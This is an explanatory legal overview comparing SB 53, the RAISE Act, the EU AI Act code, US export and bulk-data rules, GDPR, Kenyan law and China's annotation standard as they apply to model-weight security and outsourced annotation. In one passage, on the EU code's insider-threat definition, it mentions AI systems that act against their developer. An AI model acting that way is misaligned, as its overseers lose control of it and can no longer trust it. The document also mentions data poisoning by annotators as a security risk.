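The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act impose their main duties on large companies that train very large models. The EU's AI Act also sets special duties for such models, and the European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the Act in some other way.

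| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the main duties bind | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a theft of weights |
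| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

These laws affect a developer's cloud companies and data vendors through what they require of the developer. None of them binds such a company merely because it works for a developer.

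SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders, but this phrase covers them either way.

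But SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can choose modest protections as long as it describes them honestly and keeps to them. California can fine a developer that fails to follow its own framework. A developer that promised to stop all corporate espionage teams would therefore risk a fine if its own hosts had such teams. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

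SB 53's reporting duty is also narrow. A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If someone copied a model from a cloud company but hadn't yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would normally not have to report it. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees who work on catastrophic risks, which leaves out a vendor's annotators.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it. Another firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, says the act's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's.

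New York may eventually impose more requirements concerning contractors. The Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already makes banks set security requirements for their outside suppliers, and it could try something similar with AI developers. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) noted in January that the US Justice Department could challenge the Act.

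### What the EU code asks about insiders and hosts

The EU code became less specific about security during drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, would have committed developers to "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The draft also covered "associated assets", such as training data, training code and algorithmic insights.

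The final version, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, lets each developer define its own "Security Goal", but the goal has to cover outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. RAND describes the attackers that SL3 should stop in almost the same way, so the final version keeps much of SL3 without naming it. It drops most of the protection for training data. Its detailed measures concern weights, except for one under which developers check training data for signs of tampering.

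The code defines insider threats by access to "sensitive organisational resources" and doesn't limit them to employees. The definition includes spies who have infiltrated a company, AI systems that act against their developer, and accidental leaks. Under the code, developers should run background checks on "employees and contractors" who can read or change unreleased weights, who might reasonably gain that ability, or who can reach the systems that control it. A technician who can open a server at a cloud company but has no permission to read the weights might not be covered by those checks.

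Other measures do apply to the technician's workplace. A developer should keep an internal register of every device and location that stores its weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and limit physical access to data centres to people who need it. It should also arrange regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices. A developer that rents its computers can do little of this without the host's help. Habryka had to use public lists of cloud regions to guess where Claude's weights were, whereas a regulator could ask a company that had signed the code for its register.

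The code leaves developers a lot of discretion. They must use confidential computing only "as appropriate", and they can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than a model anyone can download, so a closed model can lose this protection when a better open one comes out.

Outside evaluators worry that developers could train the next model on their test questions. The code makes this harder by barring developers from storing or analysing the tests' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. Evaluators also need their own security procedures.

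### The US export control on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It didn't apply to weights that anyone could download. Copying weights to a data centre abroad is an export even if the developer keeps control of them, so the rule would have affected a developer's choice of hosts. It made exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, subject to security conditions.

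The requirement never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department said it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with other countries. It promised a replacement, but no new licence requirement specific to weights seems to have followed by December 2026.

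General export law still applies. An American company may need a licence to send unpublished weights to an embargoed country or to a company on the government's restricted list. It may also need one if it knows the weights will support a foreign weapons programme. A developer usually doesn't need a licence to use an ordinary commercial data centre in a friendly country.

### Sending personal data abroad

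The GDPR applies to an American developer that offers its chatbot to people in the EU. Article 28 requires the developer to have a contract with its vendor, and the developer also needs a legal basis for sending these users' data outside the EU.

The simplest legal basis for sending personal data outside the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. For the United States, a 2023 decision covers companies that have signed up to a set of privacy rules. Kenya and the EU have opened talks, but the Commission doesn't seem to have adopted a decision. Without one, companies mostly rely on standard contractual clauses, ready-made terms approved by the Commission. The developer also has to assess whether local laws, such as those on government surveillance, would prevent the vendor from following those terms.

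These rules also cover "onward transfers" from one non-EU country to another, so a Kenyan vendor can't avoid them by passing European users' chats to freelancers in Uganda. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Letting someone view data remotely counts as a transfer too. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely access European users' data and the company hadn't shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok appealed. Using a remote desktop to keep files off an annotator's laptop therefore doesn't exempt the developer from the transfer rules.

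Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 applies to companies established in Kenya that process personal data there, wherever the people in the data live. A labelling company in Nairobi therefore has duties towards an American whose chats it handles. It needs a written contract with the developer and appropriate security, and if it discovers a breach, it should tell the developer within 48 hours where practicable. The Act also restricts sending personal data out of Kenya, which the company has to consider when it returns the rated chats. The Kenyan inquiry into Meta's glasses falls under this law.

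The Kenyan regulator can fine a company up to 5 million shillings (about $40,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. A vendor with $1 million in turnover would pay at most $10,000. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could pay $800 million under the GDPR. But Kenyan law also makes it a crime for a processor to disclose personal data without the controller's authority, punishable by up to ten years in prison, which could deter a vendor's managers more than the fine.

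### The US bulk data rule

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2025) limits what Americans and American companies may share with certain countries. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Issues Final Rule*, some due diligence, audit and reporting duties started six months later.

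The rule lists six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also restricts "covered persons", who include companies at least half owned from those countries and foreigners who live mainly in them. The rule applies when a covered person gets access to data on more than a certain number of Americans.

| Kind of data | Threshold |
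|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other biological data of this kind, such as protein data | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images and voiceprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name linked to a device number | 100,000 people |

Each threshold covers 12 months, so small batches add up. If a dataset contains several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Data still counts towards the thresholds if a company anonymises or encrypts it.

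Selling such data to a covered person is prohibited. Hiring a covered person to work on it is "restricted", meaning the company may do it only under strict security conditions, as Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* explains. The Department of Justice treats both vendor agreements and employment agreements this way. The definition of an employment agreement excludes someone who works "as an independent contractor", but hiring a covered person as a freelancer is still restricted, because paying a freelancer for a service is a vendor agreement.

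CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, sets the security conditions. The company has to control access, keep logs, and use methods such as masking or encryption to stop the covered person from seeing sensitive data in a form that could be linked to individuals. This works for someone who maintains an encrypted database, but an annotator has to read the chat to annotate it.

A company that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For deliberate violations, the maximum is a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

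The freelancers who leaked the Roomba pictures in 2020 were in Venezuela. The rule could apply if iRobot sent such pictures there today and they showed the faces of more than 1,000 Americans. Nobody has published how many people appeared in the two million images that iRobot gave Scale AI.

### One batch of chats, two countries

Suppose an American developer wants annotators to rate chats from 200,000 users, 150,000 living in the United States and 50,000 in the EU. Of the American users, 12,000 (8%) mention their own health. The developer first hires a labelling company in Nairobi, then considers moving the work to one in Caracas.

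| Rule | Annotators in Kenya | Annotators in Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for the 50,000 Europeans | Standard clauses and an assessment of Kenyan law | Standard clauses and a more difficult assessment |
| Local data protection law, for all 200,000 | Kenya's Data Protection Act binds the vendor | No general data protection law |
| US bulk data rule, for the 150,000 Americans | Normally doesn't apply | Applies, because 12,000 people is above the health threshold |

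With a vendor in Kenya, the developer's main legal work concerns the European users' chats. It can send the Americans' chats there without special permission, though state privacy laws such as California's may require certain terms in the contract. The bulk data rule would apply only if the vendor or its annotators were covered persons, for example if a Chinese company owned half of the vendor.

After the move to Venezuela, the law covering the Europeans' chats stays the same but is harder to satisfy, because the developer can't point to a local data protection law or regulator. The Americans' chats, which the developer could send to Kenya fairly freely, now come under a national security rule because of where the annotators live. A breach would expose the same private information in Kenya or Venezuela.

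Masking the chats probably wouldn't be enough. The public version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter caught 79.5% of identifiers in legal and medical questions. At that rate, if each of the 12,000 health chats contained one identifier, the filter would miss about 2,460 identifiers. Lermen and colleagues showed that an AI agent can also identify some people from details that such filters don't remove. The developer could instead keep the Americans' health chats out of the batch, or send the Venezuelan annotators only European users' chats or invented ones.

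How the developer organises the work can also affect whether the rule applies. The rule adds together transactions between the same American company and the same foreign party, according to PolicyRisk, a compliance website. If the developer hired 100 Venezuelan freelancers directly and showed each of them a different 1,500 Americans' chats, each freelancer would see health data on about 120 people, far below the threshold. If all 100 could open one shared folder, each would have access to data on all 12,000. But the rule also bans attempts to evade it, so a developer that split the work to avoid it could still be breaking the rule.

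The Kenyan vendor might quietly pass some of the work to people in Venezuela, or a Kenyan annotator might rent an account to someone there. The American developer is liable if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that covered persons were getting access. National Law Review therefore advises American companies to know their vendors outside the six listed countries as well. A developer that had read about the trade in annotators' accounts and made no checks would find it hard to claim ignorance. The Kenyan vendor may also have broken Kenya's rules on sending personal data abroad.

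### China's standard for annotation

China has a security standard for data annotation that applies whether or not the data is personal. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), known as GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists data theft, leaks and poisoning among the main dangers. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of China's police ministry helped draft it.

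The standard is addressed to whoever organises the annotation, so it covers a data vendor directly as well as a developer that does the work itself. The organiser should:

- use a secure annotation platform, test it regularly for weaknesses and keep detailed logs of what each user does
- control who can enter the rooms where people annotate together
- secure the device and network connection of every annotator who works elsewhere
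- train annotators in data security and let them start only after they pass an exam
- give annotation and review of the same task to different people
- appoint supervisors to sample the work and look for security problems
- withdraw access from anyone who leaves or loses their permission to annotate.

Several of these rules would have helped in cases outside China. The last rule is meant to prevent what happened at Scale AI, where freelancers who had left projects could still open documents. Separate reviewers make it harder for one dishonest annotator to add poisoned examples to a dataset. When someone corrects an annotation, the organiser has to record the old and new versions, who wrote each, and when, so an investigator could trace a suspicious change.

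The standard has no rule about phones, background checks or confidentiality agreements, and it doesn't require the organiser to check that the person doing the annotation is the one who passed the exam. If the organiser uses generative AI to help with annotation, the tool must comply with Chinese AI law, but the standard doesn't cover annotators who secretly use their own chatbot.

Much of the standard concerns content. At least 3% of the annotated data should teach the model to respond safely, and the organiser has to discard a batch of such data if more than 5% of the batch fails a safety check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated an earlier draft, notes that "safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A developer in another country could copy the rules on access and logs without adopting those on content.

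The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, and it has no penalties of its own. But China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires developers to write clear annotation rules, train annotators and check samples of their work. Following the standard is one way to show that they have done so.

### What these rules leave out

Labelling guidelines, invented prompts, ideal answers and secret test tasks usually contain no personal data or weights, so neither the privacy laws nor SB 53 protects them. The EU's draft code would have covered some of this material as "associated assets". The final code still uses that term when it defines the theft of weights, but its glossary no longer explains what the term includes. The Chinese standard covers annotation regardless of what the data contains, but it is only a recommendation.

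For these materials, a developer outside China depends mainly on contracts and trade secret law. It has to discover a leak, work out who was responsible and sue them. If a vendor loses 10,000 confidential rubrics, breach-notification laws don't require it to tell anyone, though its contract probably does. If the annotators' email addresses are lost with them, the GDPR or Kenyan law may require a report about the addresses but not about the rubrics.

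Know-how is even harder to regulate. RAND notes that algorithmic insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a rule can't simply require a company to secure them in one place, as it could with weights. A law strict enough to stop annotators from using what they remember could also stop them from changing jobs.

Removing personal details from a dataset can also take it outside the GDPR but not the American bulk data rule. The GDPR doesn't apply if nobody could reasonably identify the people in the data. The American rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 Americans even if it is anonymous. A developer can therefore satisfy European law by anonymising a large American health dataset and still need to keep it from annotators in Venezuela.

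The AI laws' size thresholds exclude many models. The 70-billion-weight model that leaked from Mistral's customer was probably too small for any of the three laws, as were many of the models customers stored with Fireworks. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose serious risks in future and that it may need to pass more laws.

Outsiders can also misuse a model without taking its weights, as in the Claude Mythos Preview case. SB 53's provisions on weights don't clearly cover such misuse. Under the EU code, developers should guard against unauthorised access as well as theft. The Pentagon's planned AI security framework would go further than either, but only for AI that the Pentagon acquires.
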